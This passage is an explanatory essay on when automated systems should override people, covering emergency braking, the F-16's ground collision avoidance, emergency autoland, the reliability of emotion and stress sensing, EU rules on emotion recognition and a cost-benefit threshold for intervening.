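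A 2017 study by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these features. A warning alone was associated with 27% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and a warning combined with automatic braking with 50% fewer. If the equipment caused these differences, adding braking prevented roughly a third of the crashes that would still have happened with a warning alone. Some of the difference could instead reflect who buys each system. A later study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government estimated that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023.

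Automatic emergency braking needs no information about why the driver failed to brake. It works the same way whether the driver is furious, asleep or looking at a phone. The main risk is unnecessary braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. US regulators have investigated Honda and Tesla after drivers complained that their cars braked for no reason.

### The latest possible pull-up

Auto GCAS, the system that recovered the F-22 over Alaska, first entered service on the F-16. The F-22's version enforces a fixed minimum altitude, while the F-16's adapts to the terrain because its pilots sometimes need to fly low among hills.

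Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes software that predicts a jet's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When a crash is likely, the software prompts the pilot to avoid it. If the pilot does nothing, the software rolls the jet upright and pulls into a climb at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times heavier than normal. It returns control once the jet is on a safe path.

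The designers gave the software three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version for civil aircraft, explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the software can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, a "recovery" could fly it into the ground, so the software switches itself off. If it keeps pulling the aircraft up when there is no danger, pilots will switch it off and lose its protection. LeClair and colleagues report that pilots of small aircraft already ignore or disable warning systems that go off too often.

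The second requirement is why the machine waits until the last moment. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) turns this into a mathematical test. Suppose the machine takes over at time t₀ and the aircraft comes closest to the ground at time t_CPA. The intervention counts as necessary only if at least one control input reaches its maximum allowed value between those two times. If a gentler manoeuvre could have avoided the ground, the machine could have waited longer and given the pilot more time to act.

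The strength of the pull therefore determines how late the machine can act. In a steady pull-up from a dive at angle γ, an aircraft at speed v loses a height of roughly

h = v²(1 − cos γ) / (g(n − 1)),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the pull in multiples of g. At 600 miles per hour in a 45-degree dive, a 5 g pull needs about 1,800 feet, and a 2 g pull needs about 7,000. The formula ignores the time needed to roll upright, but it shows why a weak pull would make low flying impossible in a fast jet. At 150 miles per hour, a 2 g pull needs only about 440 feet.

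This is encouraging for small civil aircraft, whose autopilots generally stay below 2 g. These aircraft also can't climb as steeply as a fighter, so the open-source version evaluates climbing turns to the left and right as well as a straight climb. LeClair and colleagues tested an experimental system of this kind for about 61 flight hours. It rarely intervened needlessly and avoided hitting the ground in recreations of real accidents, but the tests also exposed critical software faults.

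In the F-16 tests, which ended in 2010, the software performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the tests were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1 in 560. But engineers chose the test situations, so the tests can't represent every way a real flight can go wrong.

By the latest count, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since it entered service. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2 December 2026). Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The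 Air Force had once expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. Israel will soon fit it to its own F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to add it to the Super Hornet and the Growler.

Some of these saves are beyond reasonable dispute. Airman Magazine describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor kept radioing him to recover, and thought the student had less than four seconds to live when the jet rolled upright and climbed.

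The absence of crashes is better evidence than the number of saves, because nobody has to judge what the pilot would have done. DefenceTalk quotes an official who counted 34 cases of controllable US Air Force F-16s crashing into the ground between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no such crashes in more than eight years after the system was installed. At the old rate, there would have been about 21. Even if the jets with the system flew only a quarter as much as the old fleet, we would expect about five crashes, and the probability of none would be below 1%. Better training may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain the whole change.

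The Air Force could have had this protection sooner. According to Airman Magazine, the software worked in the early 1990s, but the service halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flight hours. When he included them, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

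Pilots at first insisted on being able to overrule the machine at any time. Testing changed some minds, according to a safety note hosted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, recalled that even a slight push on the controls in the wrong direction during a recovery would take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. But pilots' input is not always harmful. In two F-16 recoveries covered by Popular Science, pilots who had fainted woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The version in service has a pilot override.

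### Landing without a pilot

Emergency autoland takes over for much longer. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, designed it for small aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) describes how it works. Anyone on board can start it by pressing a guarded button. The system then uses terrain and weather data to choose a suitable airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It also transmits an emergency code and broadcasts spoken messages to air traffic control. The FAA first certified it in 2020, and more than 2,000 aircraft now carry it.

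Autoland can also start by itself, in which case it acts unless someone vetoes it. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, this can happen when the system senses erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and gets no response from the pilot. It can also happen after a loss of cabin pressure. A separate function brings the aircraft down to an altitude where people can breathe, and autoland activates if the pilot still doesn't respond.

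The first reported use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system flew it to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it safely. The system's radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation", but both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks.

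The FAA said in a statement quoted by ABC News (2025) that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that autoland had activated. The chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, wrote in a statement reproduced in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) that the system engaged automatically and the pilots decided to leave it on. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. They monitored the system, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The company's statement doesn't explain why autoland activated with the pilots present, although the FAA's description suggests that a response from them would have prevented it.

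The crew's choice was understandable, but it put the system outside the conditions it was approved for. The Air Current reports that the flight manual limits autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation, although the FAA allows a partly incapacitated pilot to use it. Airliners that can land automatically have two or three copies of vital equipment and must meet a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators let Garmin meet a lower standard because passengers without a pilot would otherwise probably die. If the system failed in one landing in a thousand, a hypothetical figure, those passengers would still be much safer using it, but a capable crew might be safer landing by hand.

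Autoland is also designed for situations where nobody competent is watching. It can't abandon a landing and try again, and the King Air's pilots found that they could use only the emergency radio frequency unless they cancelled Autoland. The operator described the system as all-or-nothing. A more limited system would serve a conscious but overloaded crew better, such as one that flies the aircraft while the pilots choose the airport and talk to controllers. Garmin told The Air Current that it was learning from the event, and the FAA said it was investigating.

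### Why these overrides work

The most successful overrides have the narrow task of preventing one outcome that everybody agrees is bad, such as an aircraft flying into the ground. They act when only seconds remain, so deferring to the person would usually mean doing nothing. Their default action is safe in nearly every case where the machine might use it. A needless 5 g pull-up is unpleasant, but it rarely hurts anyone. Pushing the nose down, as software on the Boeing 737 MAX did after false sensor readings, is far more dangerous near the ground.

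Autoland has minutes rather than seconds to act, but it takes control mainly when no capable pilot is left. Its default action, landing the aircraft, is harder to automate in a helicopter, which often flies low and lands in confined spaces. AIN reports that the company Skyryse plans an emergency landing system for helicopters but has not yet had it certified.

Most of these machines decide by fixed rules. Trading halts use set percentages, the F-16's software compares a predicted path with a map, and defibrillators have traditionally compared measurements of the heart rhythm with set thresholds. TCAS also uses fixed rules, but its successor, ACAS X, uses a statistical model of how aircraft move, from which engineers calculate the best instruction for each situation in advance. The Air Current describes Garmin's autoland as deterministic, meaning that it responds to the same inputs in the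 same way each time. Machine learning is most common in cars, where trained networks help cameras recognise vehicles and pedestrians, though a simpler rule often decides when to brake. The record of these systems is therefore weak evidence for letting a trained model make the whole decision.

Parts of medicine meet the same conditions, and machines already act there. Implanted defibrillators shock a failing heart without anyone's approval, and many hospital drug pumps block doses above a set limit. Most medical decisions don't meet these conditions. Chest pain has several possible causes, and either giving or withholding a treatment can kill the patient. A machine also can't safely stop a surgeon whose hands are shaking while a blood vessel is bleeding.

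Military commanders often face a short deadline with no safe default. The captain of the USS Vincennes believed he had to choose between shooting down an aircraft and letting it attack his ship. A machine that blocked him from firing would have saved 290 people, but if the aircraft had been a fighter, the crew could have died. Automation can also lead a crew to fire by mistake. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery in the Gulf wrongly classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew, believing they were under attack, fired and killed both airmen.

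Police shootings raise a similar problem. A gun that locked when its software judged a suspect to be unarmed would protect some people, but it would leave an officer defenceless whenever the software was wrong. Earlier, weaker interventions look more promising. In 2014 a man in Cleveland called the police about someone with a gun, and told the call-taker that the gun was "probably fake" and the person was probably a juvenile. The dispatcher did not pass this on to the officers. One of them shot Tamir Rice, a twelve-year-old with a toy gun, within about two seconds of arriving. No machine could have judged the scene reliably in that time, but software could have shown the caller's words on the officers' screen in the minutes before they arrived.

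## What should set the machine off: the situation or the person's state

Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up when the ground is close, and emergency braking starts when the gap ahead is shrinking too fast. Both have a situation trigger: they respond to the approaching harm, whatever the pilot or driver feels. A machine with a state trigger responds to signs that the person is impaired, such as closed eyes, a racing heart or an angry voice.

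A situation trigger works only if sensors can measure the harm and designers can set a limit in advance. Nobody can set such a limit for an investor who is about to sell everything in a panic, because selling is sometimes right. A state trigger might help there. It can also act earlier, since a driver may be drowsy for several minutes before the car drifts out of its lane. But the machine has to infer the person's state from a signal, then infer from that state that the person's decision is bad, and either inference can be wrong.

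### What the sensors measure

For most systems that sense a person's state, engineers record people in known conditions, such as resting and doing hard sums, and train software to tell the recordings apart. The software then matches each new reading to the condition it most resembles.

| Signal | What the machine measures | What it shows fairly well | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and eyelids | Where the eyes point and how long they stay shut | Looking away from the task, drowsiness | Sunglasses, or a useful glance at a mirror |
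| Heart | Time between beats | Arousal | Exercise, caffeine, some medicines |
| Skin | Electrical conductance | Arousal | Heat, movement |
| Voice | Pitch, loudness and speed | Arousal | Background noise, a habit of speaking loudly |
| Typing | Speed, pauses and corrections | A change from the person's usual pattern | A second task, an unfamiliar keyboard |
| Face | Movements of the facial muscles | The movement itself, such as a frown | Conversation, concentration |

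Arousal is how activated the body is, and fear, anger and delight can all raise it. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that bodily measures do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. A machine that detects only arousal therefore can't tell a frightened user from an angry one, who may need the opposite advice.

Even arousal is harder to interpret outside the laboratory. Margondai, Von Ahlefeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-Aware Cognitive Load Management in Human-AI Teaming for Defense Operations*, cite studies in which software that combined several bodily signals detected stress with 85–95% accuracy in controlled settings. In a 2015 laboratory test by Karen Hovsepian and colleagues, a stress detector identified 89% of stressful periods and gave false alarms in 5% of the others. During a week of ordinary life, the same detector matched people's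 own reports of stress 72% of the time.

A larger field study in 2025, by Björn Siepe, Eiko Fried and colleagues, was more discouraging. It compared the stress scores from Garmin watches with the stress that about 800 students reported several times a day over three months. For most students, the score had little or no relation to how stressed they said they felt. The watches did better at measuring sleep. Self-reports are an imperfect standard, since a person's body can be tense without the person feeling stressed. Even so, a designer who wants to know when users are distressed can't rely on such a score.

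Heart measurements can also be too slow. One study that Margondai and colleagues cite found that three-minute stretches of data worked best for detecting stress. That may suit a long shift in a control room, but a startled pilot close to the ground will have recovered or crashed by then.

### Can a machine read a face?

People often don't make the face that many people expect for an emotion, such as a scowl for anger or a wide-eyed gasp for fear. Barrett and colleagues' review of the evidence for six emotions cites a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in only about 19% of emotional events. The figure ranged from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expected expression and the measured emotion was 0.32, which is better than chance but weak.

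A machine triggered only by the textbook expression would therefore miss about four emotional events in five. Its false alarm rate is harder to estimate, because most of the studies did not report how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion. Barrett says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry, and also scowl when they are not angry.

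People's expressions depend on whether they are with others as well as on what they feel. In one study in the review, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters gave the kind of smile that psychologists associate with real happiness, and all eight did so while interacting with someone. A driver alone in a car may therefore show little. People also match the textbook expressions more closely when asked to pose an emotion than when they feel one, so software that does well on posed photographs could do badly on real drivers. Even actors don't always produce the textbook expressions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found moderately reliable expressions for only three of 13 emotions: fear, happiness and surprise.

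Defenders of facial sensing argue that such research looks for too few emotions and too simple a pattern. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. Some of the researchers work at Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensing software. Human raters and a neural network labelled the expressions, and a statistical model used the labels to predict what viewers said they felt. When the researchers averaged the expressions of everyone who watched a video, the predictions correlated with the average reported feeling at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. The expressions carried information about at least 12 kinds of feeling.

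With a single recording, the correlation fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Squaring these figures shows that one face accounted for about 7% and 2% of the variation. The model was also predicting how the average viewer felt, rather than how the person in the recording felt. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, which should have made the task easier.

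So the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Facial expressions are informative when pooled across many people, which may help a film studio test a comedy on an audience. But a system in a car or cockpit has to read one person's face, and both sets of results suggest that it is a poor guide to that person's emotion. Comparing the face with the same person's usual expressions might help, but a designer would need to show that it does.

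### Why most alarms would be wrong

Even a sensor that measured arousal perfectly would not measure impairment, since people can perform well while highly aroused. Stanislav Petrov did, and the tense surgeons in Lyon seem to have done so too.

Now suppose that a much better sensor detected impairment itself. Let p be the share of decisions that are seriously impaired, s the share of those that the sensor detects, and f the share of sound decisions that set off a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is right is

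ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If 1 decision in 1,000 is seriously impaired, and the sensor detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 1.8% of its alarms would be correct. In 100,000 decisions, it would detect 90 of the 100 impaired ones and miss 10, while raising 4,995 false alarms.

Detecting the other 10 impaired decisions would barely raise the share of alarms that are right, because nearly all the alarms come from the 99,900 sound decisions. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%. The laboratory figures for Hovsepian's detector were close to those in this example, and it was designed to detect stress, which is far more common than a seriously impaired decision.

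The sensor is still of some use, because someone it flags is about 18 times as likely to be impaired as the average person. That could justify a quiet offer of help. But if the machine overrode people on every alarm, it would intervene needlessly 55 times for each time it might do some good.

### Cars that monitor their drivers

State triggers are most common in cars, where they mainly detect drowsiness and inattention. The European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026) explains that since 7 July 2026 all new cars and vans in the EU must have a system that warns distracted drivers. Drowsiness warnings were already compulsory. They often rely on steering and lane-keeping, which become less steady as a driver tires.

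The distraction system uses a camera, which sits behind the steering wheel according to Service Public, the French government's information site. Software estimates where the driver is looking. Seeing Machines, which makes this technology, gives the time limits in *Understanding Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*. If the driver keeps looking away from the road, the warning must start within 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more, and within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more. It must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks back at the road.

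This is much easier than detecting anger. The camera measures something close to the danger itself, because a driver who isn't looking at the road can't respond to what is on it. A report for the European Commission on designing the rule cites evidence that looking away appears to be the most dangerous kind of distraction. The warning still can't replace a situation trigger such as emergency braking, because in 3.5 seconds a car travels about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h. A driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about an argument, which gaze alone would not reveal.

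Other countries may adopt similar rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU's.

Some cars take over when a driver stops responding. Volkswagen's Emergency Assist, for example, first uses sounds and messages to alert a driver who has stopped steering, braking and accelerating. It then jolts the brakes. If the driver still does nothing, the car stays in its lane, switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

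The driver's state triggers this override, but the car doesn't have to infer what the driver feels. It prompts the driver several times, and a driver who never responds isn't driving, whether the cause is sleep, a stroke or panic. Repeating the prompt also prevents most false alarms, because an alert driver can touch the wheel. But a lack of response is only evidence of incapacity, not proof, and the King Air's pilots were conscious throughout their automatic landing. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, so the threshold for deciding that nobody is in control should be high.

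### Proposals for soldiers

Researchers have proposed military systems that would lighten an operator's workload when sensors detect stress. The version by Margondai and colleagues would combine heart rate variability, skin conductance and brain activity into a score used to classify the operator as calm, stressed or overloaded. It would reduce the workload slightly for a stressed operator and more for an overloaded one.

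In a test with 100 simulated operators, the adaptive system raised the share of time they were calm from 33.1% to 40.6% and reduced the share of time they were overloaded from 33.3% to 26.2%. Their average reaction time fell from 353 to 345 milliseconds.

The test was a simulation with no human participants, and its result follows largely from its assumptions. The researchers assumed that workload affected stress and that stress slowed reactions, so a machine that cut workload was bound to help. The heart and skin data came from 18 recorded car journeys, the brain signals were simulated, and the researchers had not checked how accurately their software classified stress. The test therefore can't show what would happen if the machine took work away from a soldier who was tense but coping, or gave it to a busier colleague. Margondai and colleagues recommend trials in real military settings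 and say operators should be told what the system has detected and be able to override it.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the bans in detail but are not binding.

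The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which the guidelines interpret broadly to include faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm. It does not cover software that infers emotion from the content of written text. Under the ban, work includes job interviews, volunteering and driving for an employer. Fatigue and pain count as physical states, not emotions, so a system that warns a tired lorry driver is legal. Gaze tracking that does not infer emotion is also legal.

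The guidelines read the safety exception narrowly:

- It covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud.
- It does not cover general monitoring of stress, or systems meant to detect burnout or depression.
- An employer may measure anxiety or boredom only where high stress or poor concentration creates a specific danger, as with dangerous machines or chemicals.
- The employer must first consider less intrusive ways of achieving the same purpose, and may not use the data for anything else, such as judging performance.

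A cockpit system that detected a pilot's fear could probably qualify for the exception, since lives depend on the pilot, but its maker would have to show that a terrain warning or better training could not serve the same purpose. A call centre could not use the exception to track anger among its staff, though the guidelines allow it to track anger among customers because the ban protects only workers and students.

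Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. A carmaker could offer anger detection to private motorists, but a delivery company could use it on its drivers only under the safety exception. The extra duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes emotion recognition. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay gives time to prepare standards and support. The delay did not lift the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, and the National Law Review reports that the duty to notify people about emotion recognition still applied from 2 August 2026.

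Some boundaries remain unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that tiredness and pain change people's faces in ways that software can mistake for emotion. It also raises the case of programs that detect emotion only as a secondary feature, such as one that mainly transcribes meetings. A company that sells a fatigue monitor should therefore check that it doesn't also label drivers as angry or sad.

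### Privacy, discrimination and safety

Workers and students can rarely refuse monitoring freely, because an employer or school has power over them. Information collected for safety could later affect promotion or dismissal. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy law by using AI to analyse emotion in the voices of customers and staff, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. The European Commission guidelines also warn that wearing a sensor all the time could add to stress at work, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring.

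A sensor may also make more errors for some groups. Cowen and colleagues found that people in Japan showed many emotions much less intensely than people in North America and Europe, though the expressions had similar meanings. A threshold set with American volunteers would miss more Japanese users, and one set in Japan would flag too many Americans. Adjusting for each country's average intensity greatly improved the predictions, but people within a country also differ. A medicine that slows the heart or a condition that stiffens the face could cause similar errors.

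The argument for monitoring a person's state is that other people's lives may depend on it. Passengers can't see that a pilot has fainted, and pedestrians can't control whether a driver is asleep. According to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*, the camera is the most contentious part of the new vehicle rules. The rules limit the intrusion by barring the system from identifying anyone and allowing it to keep only the data it needs to function within the car.

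These limits answer much of the privacy objection to gaze monitoring, where the signal is good and the danger is clear. They don't justify emotion sensing, because deleting every recording of a driver's face doesn't make a car any better at detecting anger. Unless the sensor measurably prevents harm, it has no safety benefit to weigh against the loss of privacy.

### When to use a state trigger

Using the person's state as the trigger is easiest to defend when a false alarm does little harm. If a control-room operator seems overloaded, the machine could hold back routine messages, display a checklist or suggest asking a colleague to check the decision. It could also lower its threshold for stepping in. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, gives credit to cars that make their collision warnings more sensitive when the driver is distracted. The risk of a collision still sets off the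 warning, but a distracted driver gets it sooner.

Combining the two triggers can also make alarms more reliable. Suppose the machine consults the sensor only in situations where 1 decision in 10 is seriously impaired. With the same 90% detection and 5% false alarms, 67% of its alarms would be right instead of 1.8%. The 67% is optimistic, because an emergency raises everyone's pulse. If the sensor also reacted to half of the people who were coping well, only 17% of its alarms would be right, and most of the improvement would come from knowing the situation. A designer should therefore test the situation trigger alone, then add the sensor and count how many more bad decisions the machine prevents.

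A machine should seldom override someone because of their state alone. The main exception is when the person has stopped acting and doesn't answer repeated prompts, and the machine has a reasonably safe action available. A racing pulse or a scowl isn't enough, and a person who shows either can still answer a question.

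## How sure the machine must be before it overrides

An alarm that is right only 1.8% of the time, like the sensor's in the earlier example, can still be useful if a correct intervention prevents far more harm than a needless one causes.

Let p be the probability that the person is about to make a harmful error, B the harm that a successful intervention prevents, s the chance that the intervention succeeds, and C the cost of a needless intervention. B and C must be in the same units, such as expected injuries. On average, stepping in prevents harm worth p·s·B and causes harm worth (1 − p)·C, so the machine should step in when

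p·s·B > (1 − p)·C.

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C / (sB + C).

Only the ratio of C to sB matters, so a designer must decide how many needless interventions are acceptable to prevent one accident, but need not put a price on a life.

### A worked example

Suppose B = 100, C = 5 and s = 1. The threshold is then 5/105, or 4.8%, so the designer accepts up to 20 needless interventions for each one that prevents an error. The sensor's 1.8% is below the threshold, so if the machine overrode people on every alarm, each override would on average prevent 1.8 units of harm and cause 4.9.

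Now suppose the machine also has evidence from the situation, such as a car ahead braking hard while the driver keeps accelerating, and that this pattern is 50 times more likely when the driver is making a serious error than when they aren't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an error by 50, from 0.018 to 0.90, which makes p about 47%. An override would now prevent 47 units of harm on average and cause fewer than 3, so the machine should act.

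Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they won't be if the emergency itself sets off the sensor. Some dependence wouldn't change the answer here, because evidence only three times as likely under error would have been enough. But changing C or s can reverse the answer, as the table shows for B = 100.

| C | s | Threshold | Sensor alone (p = 1.8%) | Sensor and situation (p = 47%) |
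|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0% | Act | Act |
| 5 | 1 | 4.8% | Don't act | Act |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9.1% | Don't act | Act |
| 5 | 0.05 | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | Don't act | Don't act |

When C is 100, a needless intervention does as much harm as the error it is meant to prevent. A police gun that locked by mistake might do nearly that much harm. When s is 0.05, an intervention would almost certainly fail, so even a small harm from it is enough to rule it out.

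### Asking before acting

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), used the same reasoning for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that estimated from an email whether its reader wanted to schedule a meeting. He gave a value to each of the four combinations of whether the program acts and whether the user wants help. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants help. The program should act when p is above the point where the lines cross. In the notation used here, C is the gap between the lines at p = 0, and sB is the gap at p = 1.

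Opening a calendar window needlessly does little harm, and LookOut's users could say whether they wanted it. An override is harder to justify because p is the probability that the person is mistaken, and the person may not think so.

Horvitz also considered asking the user. A question usually does less good than the right action and less harm than the wrong one, so asking is best when p is in a middle range. Suppose a question prevents half of the harm in the example and does 0.5 units of harm when it is needless. Asking is then better than doing nothing once p passes about 1%, and the option to ask raises the threshold for overriding from 4.8% to about 8%. The 1.8% alarm would therefore justify a question.

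Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds depend on the user's situation. Failing to help is worse when the user is rushed, which lowers the threshold for acting, but interrupting is worse when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises it. A pilot in an emergency is both rushed and concentrating, so a designer can't assume that urgency always favours stepping in.

### Why waiting often helps

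In an emergency, both p and s change from second to second. The evidence usually improves with time, while the chance of a rescue falls.

In 10,000 dives towards the ground where 1 pilot in 100 can't recover, overriding every pilot immediately would mean 9,900 needless interventions. If the machine instead waits until the last two seconds, and 99% of the capable pilots have pulled up by then, 199 aircraft are still diving, 100 of them with a pilot who can't recover. Waiting has raised p from 1% to about 50% without any sensor on the pilot. If the delay reduces s from 1 to 0.9, the threshold rises only from 4.8% to 5.3%, so the machine should now act.

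The best moment to override is therefore often the last one at which a rescue still works, which is when the F-16's software pulls up. By then a capable person would already have acted, so inaction is strong evidence of trouble. Waiting until s is 0.05 would be too late.

This argument works best when a rescue stays reliable until a known point and then quickly becomes impossible. It is weaker when the chance of success falls steadily from the start, as it does for a patient whose heart has stopped. Waiting may also raise C, because a late manoeuvre has to be more violent.

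Warnings stop being useful sooner than overrides, because the person needs time to act on them. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied how drivers in a simulated automated car responded to its suggestions. With more than 3.5 seconds, drivers chose close to the best option, judged by how people rated the gains and losses and by the system's accuracy. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the other car, whatever the system suggested. Advice that arrives two seconds before a crash may therefore achieve little, even if automatic braking would still work. The 3.5-second threshold comes from three simulated driving tasks, and a frightened driver on a real road might need longer.

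The size of B depends on what the person does next. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) examines a chess assistant that may override only a limited number of a player's moves. It picks the moves with the best expected result given how that person is likely to continue, not how a perfect player would. Similarly, a manoeuvre that an expert could follow up well may be the wrong one to start if a shaken pilot has to finish it.

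### What false alarms cost

Cars provide some of the best evidence of the harm a needless override can do. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had received 2,876 complaints about unexpected emergency braking in around 3 million Hondas, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* describes a separate investigation of about 295,000 Hondas of other models, with 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries.

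The larger investigation had about one crash for every 60 complaints. Needless braking probably ends in a crash much less often than that, because many drivers who are merely startled never complain.

A gentler intervention seems to do much less harm. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 25,900 reports of sudden slowing in 695,000 Teslas and identifies no collisions. The fault arose in cruise control and other driver assistance, not emergency braking. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds, and drivers usually cancelled it by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, though it did not rule out a defect.

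The harm from needless braking at high speed is less certain. A US rule will require new cars to brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour. In November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In preliminary tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which a designer needs to estimate C.

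False alarms also make people less willing to respond to later alarms. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues reported that primary care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reviewed a sample of overridden drug alerts and judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, but clinicians who routinely dismiss useless alerts can easily dismiss one that matters.

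The formula leaves out this effect because it treats each intervention as a separate event. A designer can include it by adding the value of lost future protection to C. Suppose one needless intervention in 20 leads the driver to switch the system off, and the system would otherwise have prevented one more error, a benefit of 100. This adds 5 to C, which doubles it and raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%.

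*When not to help* (2025) simulates this trade-off. Its simulated users decided correctly 91% of the time when the machine advised them selectively, 85% when it advised them constantly and 77% when it never did. The selective system gave no advice when the user knew the situation well. The simulation assumed that too much advice makes people disengage, so it illustrates the harm false alarms can do but is not independent evidence of that harm.

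### What else the formula leaves out

B and C can fall on different people, as when emergency braking saves a pedestrian but injures the driver behind. By the formula, the dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial should have obeyed every alert if recognising one more cardiac arrest was worth more than about 28 needless ambulance responses. Someone else waiting for one of those ambulances might reasonably think it was not.

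An override also takes a decision away from someone, which may be a loss even when the machine is right. If that loss is A per override, the threshold becomes (C + A)/(sB + C). With A = 5, it rises from 4.8% to 9.5%. Some people would reject this calculation because they think a competent adult has a right to make the decision, however good the odds. The formula doesn't include such a right, so a designer who accepts one must add it as a separate limit.

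The machine's estimate of p can also be badly wrong. The 47% in the worked example rests on the assumption that 1 decision in 1,000 is seriously impaired. If the true figure is 1 in 10,000, p is about 8%, and if it is 1 in 100,000, p is below 1% and the machine should do nothing. In a simulator or a silent trial, testers can check the estimates by collecting all the cases in which the machine put p near 10% and counting how many of those people went wrong.

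A failed sensor is a worse problem because it can both make p look high and misdirect the machine's action, as happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. A needless intervention is then unusually harmful, so using an average value of C would make the machine act too readily. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm the danger protects against this better than raising the threshold, because a failed sensor can make the danger look nearly certain.

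### Learning the rule from data

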